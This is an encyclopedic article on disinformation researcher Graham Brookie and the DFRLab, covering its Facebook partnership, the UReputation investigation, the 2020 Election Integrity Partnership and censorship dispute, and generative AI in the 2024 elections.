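# Graham Brookie on AI, disinformation and elections

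## From the White House to the Digital Forensic Research Lab, 2017 to mid-2020

Graham Brookie is an American specialist in online disinformation. He is senior director of the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), which investigates attempts to manipulate online debate, and a vice president of its parent, the Atlantic Council, an international affairs think tank in Washington, D.C. He came to the subject through government. According to his official biography, the Atlantic Council's *Graham Brookie*, his longest White House job was as adviser to the president's homeland security and counterterrorism aide, whose duties also include cybersecurity and intelligence. He worked on East Asia, the Middle East and North Africa for the National Security Council, the president's security and foreign-policy staff. His last post was in strategic communications, where he helped to assemble a coherent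 record of Barack Obama's foreign policy.

The Atlantic Council hired Brookie in May 2017 as the lab's managing editor. A year later, Mother Jones' *Facebook is Enlisting These Disinformation Detection Pros to Fight Fake News* (2018) gave his title as managing editor and acting director. The Council named him director on 22 June 2018, during the lab's annual conference in Berlin. It had started the lab in 2016, before Brookie joined, although Menn (2018), in the Reuters story *U.S. think tank's tiny lab helps Facebook battle fake social media*, credited him with founding it. The lab's researchers were already known for using geotagged selfies to show that Russian soldiers were in Ukraine.

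Menn found DFRLab's Washington staff of four around three desks, in a room twelve feet square with no nameplate on the door. DFRLab's own site later listed a total staff of more than 30 people on five continents, while Tech Policy Press' *Graham Brookie* gave a figure of more than 50 on six. Training grew too. In 2019 alone, the staff taught more than 1,500 people in thirty countries, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Digital Forensic Research Lab*. Some of the early work had nothing to do with elections. *Breaking Ghouta* (2018), which Brookie wrote with eight others, used public evidence to document the destruction of a district outside Damascus in the Syrian war.

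### What the lab was looking for

Disinformation is false or misleading material spread with intent to deceive. Misinformation is such material spread without that intent, as when a person passes on a rumour in good faith. An influence operation is an organised effort to shape what a public believes or does, often by hiding who is behind it. It can succeed without using false statements.

Facebook had its own term, coordinated inauthentic behaviour, for networks of accounts that work together and mislead people about who runs them. This lets the company remove a network for misleading people about identity without deciding whether its posts are true. Facebook's *May 2020 Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior Report* (2020) reserved the term for domestic, non-government campaigns. It classed the same conduct on behalf of a government or a foreign actor as "foreign or government interference", which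 carried heavier penalties.

Brookie set out his early views in DFRLab's *Why We're Partnering With Facebook on Election Integrity*, a post of 17 May 2018. He wrote that disinformation is older than the printing press, but that technology now lets it spread on an industrial scale. In elections, the lab had seen a mixture of deliberate falsehood, honest error, existing social rifts and growing polarisation. His example was Malaysia, where two hashtags aimed at opposition parties had just reached more than 300,000 users before a vote. He noted that most of the accounts pushing the hashtags were fake, but that the users they reached were probably real citizens.

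He also conceded that some of the tactics he listed fell within acceptable politics. He thought the cases were all designed to drive citizens apart. That is a shaky test, since plenty of honest campaigning divides people and an outsider can rarely prove intent. The lab's actual investigations rely on firmer criteria, such as whether accounts are genuine and whether someone is coordinating them.

That August, after Facebook removed a set of pages posing as American activists, the Atlantic Council (2018) reported Brookie's view that such operations often infiltrate genuine political movements and use them to polarise. On the day of the November midterms, he told the Washington Post that domestic disinformation was "much larger than any foreign influence operation" (Atlantic Council, *Graham Brookie Quoted in Washington Post on Americans Peddling Disinformation*, 2018). He stated this as an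 opinion ("I think") and gave no count. His view ran contrary to the prevailing focus on foreign interference and to the emphasis of his own lab's work with Facebook that year, much of which concerned suspected Russian accounts.

He talked about resilience more than removal as a remedy. Democratic resilience is the ability of a democracy's institutions and public to withstand manipulation and keep working. Information integrity, a related goal, means that people can get accurate information and tell where it comes from.

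Artificial intelligence was a small part of this work. In 2019 the lab worked with Facebook to expose what the Council called the first widespread use of AI-generated profile photos. The photos were an early product of generative AI, systems that produce text, images, sound or video on request. They showed invented faces on fake accounts, so they were not deepfakes, which are AI-made or AI-altered sound, images or video that show a real person saying or doing something they did not.

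### Facebook as partner and donor

In May 2018 Facebook was under heavy criticism for missing the Russian campaign around the 2016 election, and it was expanding its trust and safety work, the staff, rules and tools with which an online service limits abuse by its users. Harbath (2018) wrote for the company in *Announcing New Election Partnership With the Atlantic Council* that DFRLab's experts would work closely with its security, policy and product teams and give them real-time warnings of disinformation campaigns. Facebook would also "use" the Council's monitoring missions during elections. Brookie wrote the same day that the lab would not be monitoring elections for Facebook and would keep a critical eye on all platforms, including Facebook. The two statements don't quite contradict each other, but a reader of both could fairly wonder whether the lab was working for Facebook.

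The lab's first big test came in July, when Facebook removed 32 pages and accounts. DFRLab's *#TrollTracker* records that Facebook shared eight of the pages with the lab 24 hours beforehand. The lab's researchers noticed that posts on one page dropped "the" and "a" and muddled singular and plural verbs, habits typical of native Russian speakers and familiar from the troll accounts of 2014 to 2017. Facebook declined to say who was responsible, though the lab could. Facebook's security chief, Alex Stamos, argued that companies lack the information to connect an online campaign with a state's political goals. Menn also offered a less flattering reason, that accusing a government is awkward for a company that wants to do business in that government's market.

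Facebook also gave an undisclosed amount of money. Brookie told Menn that it put the company at the top of the Atlantic Council's donor list, beside the British government. The Council's *2019 honor roll of contributors* lists Facebook among the donors of $1 million or more. The company, since renamed Meta, was still in that tier in the Council's *2023 Honor roll of contributors* (2024) but not in its *2025 honor roll of contributors* (2026).

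Miranda Bogen, a policy analyst at the technology nonprofit Upturn, told Mother Jones that people might ask whether groups that rely on a friendly relationship with Facebook could stay neutral when they might lose access because of their conclusions. A harsher critic, on ZNetwork, called the Council's funding a glaring conflict of interest and complained that the lab had done no work on the American government's own covert propaganda.

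Brookie replied that he expected scepticism and wanted more of it. He wrote that the lab protected itself by publishing findings "in a way that anyone with access to the internet can verify them". As a further safeguard, the Atlantic Council's donor policy is to accept gifts on condition that the Council keeps its intellectual independence and control over any content they pay for.

This is a decent answer to the charge of invented findings, because a reader who distrusts the funder can redo the search. It is a much weaker answer to concerns about which networks the lab examines and which it never hears about. A donor's letter also doesn't address Bogen's point about access. There is some evidence of the lab's independence. The embassy of the United Arab Emirates was also a top-tier donor in 2019, yet that August the lab published on a network linked to public relations firms in Egypt and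 the Emirates, though not to the Emirati state. The joint cases with Facebook are a weaker test of independence, because the company had already decided to remove the accounts and publicity about them did it little harm.

### The method

An open-source investigation uses only publicly available evidence, such as posts, web records and satellite images, so that others can check it. At the lab's 2019 conference its senior fellows Andy Carvin and Ben Nimmo gave three criteria for such work, which DFRLab's *360/OS 2019* (2019) lists as transparency, replicability and accountability. In practice an investigation runs roughly like this:

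1. Find something odd. It may be a page that resembles one from an earlier operation, or a sample that a platform has shared.
2. Save it, with screenshots and copies in public archives, because suspicious accounts tend to vanish once someone asks about them.
3. Test for coordination. Investigators look for things that independent accounts would be unlikely to share: creation dates, website registrations, identical articles, the location of administrators.
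4. Attribute the operation, which means reaching a judgement, with stated evidence, about who ran it.
5. Publish the evidence along with the conclusion, so that readers can retrace the steps.

Attribution is the easiest part of such work to get wrong, and the lab's better reports are careful about it. In DFRLab's *#TrollTracker* (2018), on accounts that Facebook removed around the midterms, the researchers found images with the watermark of a known Russian troll account. They wrote that this did not by itself confirm a link; anyone can repost a picture. DFRLab's *Operation Secondary Infektion* (2019) compared an operation's tradecraft to that of an intelligence service but did not name a particular Russian actor, because open sources could not identify one with high confidence. The platforms held the fuller evidence. The Carnegie Endowment (2022) still found no consensus on standards in the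 field, and advised investigators to consider other explanations and to explain the weaknesses of their methods.

### UReputation

The lab's investigation of the Tunisian communications firm UReputation, published on 5 June 2020, is a full-length example of the method. DFRLab's web page lists Brookie third in a joint byline of twelve, but the report itself credits Carvin as principal researcher and author and lists Brookie under editorial support.

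In May 2019 Facebook removed a network that belonged to the Israeli firm Archimedes Group and included a bogus Tunisian fact-checker. When another fact-checking page, "Fake News Checking", appeared that August before Tunisia's presidential election, the lab began investigating. This page had an identifiable co-founder, the journalist Moëz Bhar, but its Twitter account dated from 2015 and showed no tweets before August 2019. Carvin explains in *Operation Carthage* that the lab searched for other users' replies to the deleted tweets and worked out that the account had once belonged to a Tunisian news service. Bhar's LinkedIn profile showed that he had worked since 2014 with UReputation, a firm that advertised "cyberinfluence". Bhar told the lab that the page was the work of five friends with no ties to any party or company.

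The lab then tested for coordination. Bhar contributed to a news site called Revue de l'Afrique. The six other journalists listed there all had suspended Twitter accounts, and the lab could not match their photographs to anyone. Bhar also wrote for a second site, Afrika News, which carried the same lead story under a different author's name.

The strongest evidence came from web records. The lab used a tool that lists a website's subdomains and found a test area on UReputation's server with a mock-up of a site for CERPMA, a supposed polling firm in the Comoros. A nearly identical site was live under CERPMA's own address. A Facebook page posing as a Comorian news outlet had published a CERPMA "poll" with President Azali Assoumani in sixth place, below 11 percent. Two weeks later he won with more than 60 percent. When the lab asked Bhar about CERPMA in October 2019, he denied knowing anything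 about it. Later that day, the pages on UReputation's server became inaccessible to the public.

Coincidence is a poor explanation for that mock-up. A more plausible alternative is that UReputation built websites for clients while somebody else ran the Facebook pages, and public records alone could not rule that out. So that October the lab took its findings to Facebook and asked whether the company could detect coordination that outsiders could not.

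Facebook announced the removal eight months later, on the day the lab published. It took down 446 pages, 182 user accounts, 96 groups, 209 Instagram accounts and 60 events. Facebook said an internal investigation had found the network and linked it to UReputation, and did not mention the lab's approach. About 3.8 million accounts had followed at least one of the pages, and the operation had spent around $331,000 on Facebook advertising.

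The lab then reviewed more than 500 of these assets. Carvin counts ten countries, but his list leaves out Togo, to which he devotes several pages, so there were at least eleven. In Togo, at least 11 new pages supporting President Faure Gnassingbé had appeared in January 2020, three months after the lab alerted Facebook, and the company did not act until after the election. Many of the pages had administrators in Tunisia, and UReputation's server held a near copy of Gnassingbé's campaign website. In Côte d'Ivoire, at least 50 assets promoted the former president Henri Konan Bédié, some of them since 2016.

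Carvin inferred a profit motive from the lack of any consistent ideology, but he produced no contract or payment from a candidate. He called UReputation's link to Lotfi Bel Hadj, a Tunisian-French businessman, "somewhat unclear", though the address of Bel Hadj's company nearly matched the one used to register two election-related websites. No one established an effect on votes. Nabil Karoui, whom the Tunisian pages favoured, lost, as did the candidate promoted in the Comoros. Gnassingbé won in a landslide, but his family had held power since 1967. The follower count is a poor measure of political influence, since some of the removed pages were ordinary marketing for musicians, restaurants and doctors. The pages deceived readers mainly about who was speaking, and much of the content was not outright false.

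The case also casts doubt on Brookie's promise that anyone online can verify the lab's findings. A reader in 2020 could look up the domain registrations and compare the websites, but Facebook had supplied the administrators' locations, the advertising totals and its own reasons for blaming UReputation, and the pages were no longer online.

Tunisians had a practical reason to want that evidence. On 29 May 2020, a week before the announcement, Facebook disabled at least 60 accounts there without warning, including those of journalists and activists. In *Transparency required*, the digital rights group Access Now suggested the accounts might have been collateral damage from the UReputation removals, but said this was speculation. Facebook blamed a "technical error". Access Now and a Tunisian partner got 28 of the accounts restored, but Facebook did not say whether any of the 60 had been connected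 to the case.

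## The 2020 election, testimony to Congress and the charge of censorship

On 26 July 2020, a hundred days before the American presidential election, DFRLab and three other research groups formed the Election Integrity Partnership to catch false claims about voting while they were still spreading. The other members were the Stanford Internet Observatory, where Facebook's former security chief Alex Stamos now worked; the University of Washington's Center for an Informed Public; and Graphika, a firm that analyses social media. Brookie led DFRLab's team with Emerson Brooking, a resident fellow at the lab. At its peak the project had 120 analysts, many of them students.

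The idea came from four Stanford students with internships at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of the Department of Homeland Security that helps protect election systems. The partnership explained in its final report, *The Long Fuse* (2021), that no federal agency was responsible for monitoring and correcting false claims about elections, and that the First Amendment's protection of speech probably ruled out police action against claims by Americans. Local election officials had nowhere to send a rumour for assessment. The students took the problem to the Observatory's leaders, who assembled the coalition in consultation with CISA.

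The partnership judged what people said, and many of those people were Americans posting as themselves. This work differed from exposing fake accounts like UReputation's.

### From tip to ticket

The partnership covered four kinds of content: false information about voting procedures, attempts to frighten or deter voters, encouragement to commit fraud, and unsupported claims that the results were illegitimate. It left out attacks on candidates' character.

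The partnership logged each report as a ticket, as a company help desk would. A ticket might concern one post or a rumour with hundreds of links. The partnership's own people opened 79 percent of the tickets. Another 16 percent came from the Center for Internet Security, a nonprofit that passed on reports from state and local election officials. The remaining sources included the State Department's Global Engagement Center, whose official task was to counter foreign propaganda, the civil rights group NAACP and the Democratic National Committee. The partnership listed no Republican counterpart to the committee.

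A first tier of analysts archived the material, decided whether it was in scope, looked for an outside fact-check and rated its severity. Senior analysts from all four groups then investigated where the claim started, how it spread and whether anyone was coordinating it. This was close to the lab's usual open-source method, but much faster. A third tier of managers from each group's leadership decided whether to alert a platform, inform officials, publish something or keep watching.

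Facebook, Google, Twitter, TikTok and several smaller companies had representatives with access to the system. Staff at the Election Integrity Partnership alerted a platform to a ticket by tagging it, and were supposed to do so only if the content seemed to break that platform's published policies. Managers were supposed to sign off on these alerts, but the partnership also wrote that "an analyst or manager" could add a platform, and in its worked example a senior analyst did so. In that example, a civic group had reported well-meant voting advice on Facebook that was wrong for some states. A first-tier analyst found the same wording on other platforms, the senior analyst tagged Facebook and Twitter, and a manager then brought in the Center for Internet Security. The project dealt with this kind of unintentional misinformation as well as disinformation.

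Fact-checking was a weak point. Analysts found an outside fact-check for only about 42 percent of the in-scope tickets. Some of the others concerned incitement to violence, which is hard to fact-check, and some had spread too little to interest a fact-checker. Others involved claims that were hard to prove or disprove, such as an unconfirmed story from a whistleblower, and for these the analysts had to rely heavily on their own judgment of what was misleading.

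### What the platforms did

Between 3 September and 19 November the partnership processed 639 in-scope tickets, 142 of them on Election Day. About 72 percent of the tickets involved attempts to delegitimise the result. Staff tagged an outside organisation, such as a platform or the Center for Internet Security, in 363 tickets. Twitter responded to 84 percent of the 220 tickets that tagged it, and Facebook to 76 percent of its 158. A response meant only that the company had confirmed it was looking into the ticket.

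The partnership measured the platforms' responses by link rather than by ticket. On 7 December it ran a program that visited 4,832 web addresses from the tickets and recorded what an American user would see. The platforms had acted on 35 percent of them, labelling 21 percent, removing 13 percent and putting 1 percent behind a warning. They had taken no visible action on the other 65 percent. TikTok was the strictest, removing 64 percent of its reported links.

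These figures could be too high or too low. The program couldn't tell whether a platform had removed a post or its author had deleted it, and it couldn't detect whether a platform had quietly shown a post to fewer people. Taken at face value, the figures mean roughly 630 links had disappeared.

Fewer than 1 percent of the tickets related to foreign interference. That fits Brookie's 2018 view that domestic disinformation was the larger problem, but it doesn't test that view well. The analysts were looking for false claims about voting, prioritized swing states, and could not monitor languages that few Americans speak.

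### Scoring claims of foreign interference

Brookie was also wary of claims that foreigners were behind online quarrels. In early 2020 Senator Bernie Sanders, then seeking the Democratic nomination, suggested that Russian interference might explain the conduct of some of his supporters online. Brookie responded, in the Atlantic Council's *Graham Brookie in the Washington Post* (2020), that the lab had seen "no evidence in open sources" of this during that election cycle, which did not rule out evidence unavailable to the public.

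That September the lab applied the same caution in a public database, the Foreign Interference Attribution Tracker, which Brookie directed with Brooking. It collected and graded allegations of foreign interference in the election, starting with 65 cases involving 17 countries, according to DFRLab's *Making sense of foreign interference claims* (2020). To qualify, a claim had to concern mainly digital interference, bear on the 2020 election and be new. Whether it counted as new depended partly on who made it. Anything from a president or former president generally counted, whatever the evidence, while an article by a mid-level official had to contain something previously undisclosed.

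The researchers gave each claim two numbers. Its impact was the sum of Facebook and Reddit engagements and Twitter shares for related articles over the following seven days. Its attribution score was the number of true statements out of a list of 18, at one point each:

| Group | Points | Examples of what earns a point |
|---|---|---|
| Credibility | 5 | The source has no direct financial interest in the finding and no tie to a political campaign |
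| Objectivity | 3 | The wording avoids bias, and the headline matches the content |
| Evidence | 5 | The claim identifies who was responsible and explains their methods |
| Transparency | 5 | Readers can get at the data and replicate the finding from open sources |

The lab considered a claim with 15 points or more especially reliable, and advised careful scrutiny of anything with six or fewer.

This is a sensible checklist, but it measures how well somebody has made a claim, and a well-made claim can still be wrong. An accurate headline counts for as many points as independent corroboration. A source also gets a point for relying on information that only it could have, such as classified intelligence, which readers can't check.

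In the early results, two of the claims with the most impact were among the least transparent. One was vague news in February that intelligence officials had told the Sanders campaign of Russian attempts to interfere. The other was an allegation by unnamed officials in May that "foreign adversaries" were infiltrating the George Floyd protests. American officials were also more likely than others to accuse China. Of their 24 claims about Russia or China, ten were about China, compared with nine of the 32 from everyone else. Every claim about China came after the pandemic had begun in the United States. Politics may explain this, but the numbers are small, and China's own behaviour may have changed.

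DFRLab also found that the most transparent allegations generally came from American technology companies. The finding is believable because the companies hold the account data, but it also reflected well on an industry that included Facebook, a Council donor.

Some allegations of foreign interference in the 2020 election contradicted each other. DFRLab's *Evaluating contradictory foreign interference allegations in the 2020 U.S. election* (2020) describes sorting coverage of a disputed event by explanation to measure how far each explanation had spread. DFRLab (2024) brought the tracker back for the next presidential election.

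### Testimony

No record has turned up of Brookie testifying to Congress or giving evidence to another parliament, and the Atlantic Council's testimony lists for December 2018 to June 2019 and April 2024 to August 2026 do not include him. His views on foreign influence in this period have to be drawn from public statements such as the one about Sanders.

People around him did testify. Rose Jackson, who ran the lab's Democracy + Tech Initiative, appeared before a Senate communications subcommittee on 9 December 2021, at the hearing *Disrupting Dangerous Algorithms*. She called on Congress, the White House and the rest of government to take a comprehensive, rights-based approach to technology, according to DFRLab's *Democracy + Tech Initiative Director Rose Jackson Testifies to Senate* (2021). Renée DiResta, the Stanford Internet Observatory's research manager during the project, presented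 the partnership's findings to a House elections subcommittee in July 2022, according to the Observatory's *Renée DiResta of SIO testifies before the Committee on House Administration* (2022).

### The censorship charge

By 2023 Republicans controlled the House, and some of them saw the partnership as a way for the government to suppress speech through private organizations. The writer Michael Shellenberger (2023) named DFRLab and its three partners in written testimony that March. He quoted the law professor Jonathan Turley: "the government cannot do indirectly what it is prohibited from doing directly".

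Dan Bishop, a Republican from North Carolina, set out the argument in full on 11 May 2023, when he chaired the hearing published as the House Homeland Security Committee's *Censorship Laundering* (2023). He said that CISA had begun with foreign disinformation and had drifted into policing what Americans said. According to Bishop, the agency knew that this raised constitutional problems, so it helped create outside bodies to do the work. He played a video of Stamos explaining that CISA had lacked the money and legal authority, and that the four institutions had tried to "fill the gap of the things that the Government could not do themselves". Bishop accepted that nobody should post false polling locations to stop people from voting.

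Bishop's claim that the government was involved is well supported. The partnership's own report confirms that its founders consulted CISA, that a State Department office filed tickets and that government partners joined in discussing some of them. His claim about funding is less well supported. He said that the government had "supported and funded" such groups, but the partnership's acknowledgements credit mainly private foundations and the Atlantic Council, along with federal research grants to some of the University of Washington contributors, and CISA is not among the funders.

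His figures are even weaker. He cited 22 million tweets and retweets "categorized as misinformation subject to censorship", but the partnership's tickets contained 4,832 links. Those links were often only examples, so the platforms may have acted on other copies too. Even so, researchers can categorise a tweet without anyone removing it.

Glenn Ivey, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, argued in his opening statement that the hearing should have dealt with foreign disinformation and Donald Trump's false claims of a stolen election. Even if those subjects deserved priority, his argument doesn't answer the constitutional objection.

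The charge came up again on 1 April 2025 at a House Foreign Affairs Committee hearing, published as *Censorship Industrial Complex* (2025). Matt Taibbi, a journalist who had reported on Twitter's internal documents, described the partnership as an organisation "designed to funnel complaints to multiple internet platforms at once". He said its complaints often came with a recommendation to remove a post, limit its spread or restrict the account.

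Nina Jankowicz, who had briefly led a Department of Homeland Security board on disinformation, defended the researchers. In her written statement, Jankowicz (2025) called the censorship story a fiction that itself suppressed speech and obstructed research. She told the members that Congress had overwhelmed researchers with demands for documents, and that "research is speech, government funded or not".

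She is right that a private researcher, like anyone else, may tell a company that a post breaks its rules. It is harder to judge cases where officials use the same channel, because a company might take a government request as an order. The best evidence against that reading is that the platforms took no visible action on 65 percent of the links, which would be odd if they believed they were under orders, but this doesn't show why they acted on the rest.

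Little of this concerns DFRLab specifically. The CISA interns and Stamos were from Stanford. Bishop's opening statement did not name the lab. Taibbi briefly forgot it when listing the four members from memory, and Shellenberger named it only together with its partners. The lab does share responsibility for the joint system, since its senior analysts assessed tickets and its leadership was represented among the managers who approved alerts. The ticket statistics don't separate the four members, so they don't show how many alerts DFRLab was responsible for.

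### Murthy v. Missouri

The constitutional question reached the Supreme Court in a case against federal officials rather than the researchers. The plaintiffs were Missouri, Louisiana and five individuals, including Martin Kulldorff, an epidemiologist who had testified at Bishop's hearing. Another was Jim Hoft, founder of the Gateway Pundit, which the Election Integrity Partnership had listed as one of the top two websites spreading misinformation in its data. A federal appeals court had upheld an order that barred the White House, CISA and several other agencies from coercing or significantly encouraging platforms to suppress protected speech.

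On 26 June 2024 the Supreme Court reversed that decision by six votes to three. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote for the majority that the plaintiffs lacked standing, the legal right to bring the case. Because they wanted an order governing future conduct, they had to show a substantial risk that a platform would soon restrict their speech, that a government defendant would be the cause, and that a court order would help. The majority held that they had not, because the platforms had their own reasons to moderate content and had often used their own judgement, which made past restrictions poor evidence that officials would cause future ones.

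The Court therefore did not decide whether any official had violated the First Amendment, where lawful persuasion of a platform becomes unlawful pressure, or whether the partnership's own work was lawful. Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Clarence Thomas and Neil Gorsuch, dissented. He thought at least one plaintiff had standing and was likely to win her First Amendment claim.

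## Generative AI and the elections of 2023 and 2024

While House Republicans were attacking the 2020 partnership, DFRLab had moved on to the wider problem of keeping the next generation of online services from repeating the last one's failures. In December 2022, weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the lab began recruiting experts for a Task Force for a Trustworthy Future Web. The group started work in February 2023 and published its report that June.

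### The Task Force for a Trustworthy Future Web

Kat Duffy directed the Task Force, which had about forty members. Some worked at companies such as Discord and Roblox, and others at universities, civil rights groups and digital rights organisations. Dave Willner, then OpenAI's head of trust and safety, was also a member. Two philanthropies, Schmidt Futures and the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation, paid for the project, and a Schmidt Futures fellow sat on its steering committee.

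Brookie was not a member of the group behind the Atlantic Council's *Scaling Trust on the Web* (2023), though Rose Jackson of DFRLab sat on its steering committee. Duffy thanks Brookie and several colleagues in the report for their "support, guidance, and diligence". According to the report, its analysis does not represent any individual member's opinion, so it is a poor guide to what Brookie thought.

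The Task Force started from the premise that "that which occurs offline will occur online". No technology has cured racism or ended struggles for power, and a free society has to tolerate some harm online, as it does elsewhere. But companies' design and revenue choices can make the harm better or worse, and the Task Force thought their incentives were bad. Executives tend to see trust and safety as a cost, partly because nobody has a good way to measure what it achieves, and venture capital investors rarely ask about it. New regulation, above all the European Union's Digital Services Act, was forcing companies to pay attention, but some members feared that companies would do only what the law required.

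Most of the recommendations were for philanthropists. The Task Force wanted them to pay for research on the business value of safety, professional training, protection for moderators and researchers, and a nonprofit that would give smaller platforms free or cheap moderation tools. Foundations funded the project, which is some reason to doubt its finding that they are "uniquely capable" of fixing things, though the Task Force was open about having chosen that focus. It also suggested a body for platforms to share information about threats, perhaps with a pilot on elections. A pilot that included officials would have invited the same complaint as the Election Integrity Partnership.

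The report has about two pages on generative AI, which it says cuts the money, time and skill needed to make large amounts of realistic false content. It also says that automation produces content "more convincing than previous forms", but gives no figure for how much more convincing. The Task Force worried that deepfakes would overwhelm moderators, and that people had not yet learned to doubt video as they doubt text. It also saw uses for the same models in moderation, such as catching spam and sorting posts in languages that companies neglect. It left open whether watermarks, signals that mark content as AI-made, would help much.

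### Cheaper, more persuasive, easier to deny

Warnings about AI and elections often ran together three claims that can be true or false separately:

- **Cost:** AI makes false content cheaper and faster to produce.
- **Persuasion:** AI makes that content better at changing what people believe or do.
- **Denial:** once people know that convincing fakes exist, they can dismiss real evidence as fake.

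The Task Force report made claims about both cost and persuasion. The difference between the two matters because something can be cheap without being persuasive. Spam, for example, costs almost nothing to send and persuades almost nobody.

Brookie's own position is narrower. On 17 September 2024, he and his colleague Dina Sadek published *US catches Russia red-handed attempting to manipulate 2024 presidential election*, a DFRLab explainer on American legal actions against Russia. They wrote that generative AI could speed up the production of content and make it "more culturally attuned or engageable". This supports the claim that AI makes disinformation easier to produce, but only partly supports the claim that AI makes it more persuasive, because they wrote only that AI could have these effects and a post that attracts more clicks need not change anyone's mind. They then quoted OpenAI's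 finding from May that influence operations using its tools had not gained meaningfully more engagement or reach as a result. OpenAI had an obvious interest in that finding, but Brookie and Sadek did not dispute it.

No statement by Brookie on generative AI from 2023 has turned up, nor has one in which he warns of the "liar's dividend", the benefit to a public figure who escapes a scandal by calling the evidence AI-made. Dean Jackson, a nonresident fellow at DFRLab, and Meghan Conroy, a former fellow, gave that warning in *Apocalypse later?* (2024).

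The Russian case shows how limited a part AI played. The Justice Department seized 32 web domains, many of them part of an operation known as Doppelganger, which imitated outlets such as Fox News and the Washington Post. AI wrote some of the material for these sites. On the same day, the department charged two employees of RT, the Russian state broadcaster, over an alleged $10 million scheme to fund a media company in Tennessee. The company's nearly 2,000 videos drew more than 16 million views on YouTube. Its presenters were well-known commentators, some of whom had heard that the money came from "Eduard Grigoriann", a person who did not exist. Several said they were victims of the scheme. If the charges are right, Russia used AI to help fill imitation websites but paid commentators with existing followings to reach an audience.

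In the Atlantic Council's *The US just accused Russia of meddling in the 2024 election*, Brookie wrote on 4 September that there was "little evidence" of Russia directly changing many hearts or minds, despite the millions of views. According to the explainer, measuring the impact would take substantially more data on public opinion.

### A cloned president

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received an automated call in what sounded like Joe Biden's voice. It used "malarkey", a favourite word of Biden's, and told them, "Your vote makes a difference in November, not this Tuesday." The message falsely implied, as The Conversation explained, that anyone who voted in the primary would lose the right to vote in the general election. Biden was not on the ballot, because of a dispute between national and state Democrats over the primary's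 date, and the call worked against his supporters' efforts to get people to write in his name.

The robocall came to light quickly because whoever placed it had faked the caller ID to show the number of Kathy Sullivan, a Democratic activist. Keith (2024) reported in *New Hampshire investigates a robocall that was made to sound like Biden* that Sullivan was out at dinner when she noticed ten missed calls. She returned one and reached a woman who said that Joe Biden had just phoned her. By the day of the primary, the state's attorney general was investigating.

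Steve Kramer, a political consultant, was behind the call. He told the Associated Press that he had paid a New Orleans street magician $150 to make the recording (Ramer, 2024). He said he wanted to warn people about AI rather than influence the vote. At the time he was working for Dean Phillips, a congressman challenging Biden for the nomination. The Phillips campaign paid Kramer more than $250,000 but denied any part in the call, according to the Granite State News Collaborative's *Artificial intelligence in elections generates apprehension and acceptance*. News21 reported that the League of Women Voters sued Kramer and the businesses that had sent out the calls.

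The case is strong evidence that a president's voice can be faked cheaply, since this imitation cost $150. But the automated calling and faked caller ID were old tricks, and a good impressionist could have read the same script. The case is much weaker evidence about persuasion. No measurement has been found of how many people stayed at home, and if some did, the lie about losing their November vote may have mattered more than the quality of the voice.

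Jackson and Conroy's experts thought a damaging deepfake was most likely to be audio, which is cheap to make and hard to detect. Before Slovakia's 2023 parliamentary election, a fake recording portrayed a candidate discussing election fraud and threatening to raise the price of beer. Meta's rules did not cover it because they then applied only to synthetic video. Jackson and Conroy thought the New Hampshire case needed no new law on AI, because investigators could use existing rules against voter suppression by robocall. The investigation was still open when they wrote, so it was early to say the existing rules were enough.

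### A real crowd

In August 2024 Donald Trump falsely claimed that Kamala Harris had used AI to fake a photograph of a crowd greeting her plane. "There was nobody at the plane," he wrote. Thousands of people were there, and journalists took their own pictures. The plane's shiny side did not reflect the crowd because the plane was at an angle to it, but a viral post argued that the missing reflection proved the photograph was fake.

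Jackson and Conroy point out that this is not quite the liar's dividend, because Trump was denying evidence of an opponent's popularity rather than escaping blame. It still supports the claim about denial rather strongly, since he needed no AI to make the denial, only an audience that had heard AI could fake a crowd.

It is unclear whether he gained from it. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes, and actual deepfakes*, reported evidence from several studies that politicians can win support by falsely calling real scandals about themselves fake. The tactic is therefore plausible in general, but the studies concern scandals, and a rally is far easier to check than most scandals. A private recording with no witnesses is a better test of the tactic. Jackson and Conroy cite Roger Stone, an ally of Trump, who insisted that a potentially incriminating recording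 was an AI forgery, and candidates in Argentina's 2023 election who dismissed authentic videos as deepfakes.

### Foreign interference on election day

DFRLab relaunched its database of interference claims in October 2024. On 5 November, DFRLab's Emerson Brooking said in the Atlantic Council's *What to know about foreign meddling in the US election* (2024) that the volume of foreign interference had already passed that of 2016 and 2020. Brookie later told NPR, in *Foreign influence efforts reached a fever pitch during the 2024 elections* (2024), that the volume of online foreign influence efforts aimed at American elections was the highest yet.

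The experts gave each country a different role:

- **Russia** was the most active. Brooking pointed to the money for American media and to tens of thousands of false stories and staged videos aimed at swing states.
- **Iran** tried to break into presidential campaigns and leak what it found. Hackers tied to Iran did get documents from Trump's campaign, according to NPR.
- **China** also tried to breach campaigns, according to Sadek. Kenton Thibaut said that its influence operations concentrated on lower-level races and on politicians it considered hostile. They used fake American personas and generative AI on more than fifty platforms, but seldom on the Chinese-owned TikTok.

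The countries' efforts sometimes overlapped. DFRLab analysts found fake accounts in China spreading Russia-linked videos about voting, as The Kyiv Independent's *Chinese accounts linked to Russian election disinformation* reported.

Several of these operations used AI. DFRLab's *What to expect from foreign threat actors following the 2024 US election* (2024), by Sadek and Max Rizzuto, describes an Iranian campaign that used language models to produce plagiarised and false articles against both parties. It also describes a video, seen by millions, in which a supposed former student accused Tim Walz, Harris's running mate, of sexual abuse. Sadek and Rizzuto call the video AI-generated. The real former student told the Associated Press that it was an impersonation, and American intelligence officials blamed Russia.

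The claim of record volume deserves some caution, because more reports could reflect more interference, more disclosure or both. When the lab launched its 2024 tracker, American government statements and actions made up half of the attributions in it. Brookie and Sadek say the government had become much more willing to expose foreign operations, with assessments almost every month.

Brookie said on election day that the high volume did not appear to have significantly changed Americans' opinions or behaviour. That is a sensible reading of the evidence, but he gave it before the polls had closed and without the opinion data he had called necessary in September. Brooking added that Americans were spreading far more dangerous falsehoods among themselves, which is close to what Brookie had said in 2018.

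The most disruptive act of the day was a series of hoax bomb threats, which had nothing to do with AI. They reached polling places in Georgia, Pennsylvania, Michigan, Wisconsin and the Navajo Nation in Arizona, and many apparently came from Russian email domains. Brooking attributed the threats to Russian actors. Brookie was more careful, telling NPR that if investigators confirmed Russia's role, it would be "really, really significant and measurable foreign interference". His caution was the better judgement, because anyone can send email from a Russian domain. NPR found no sign that the delays caused by the threats had changed the result.

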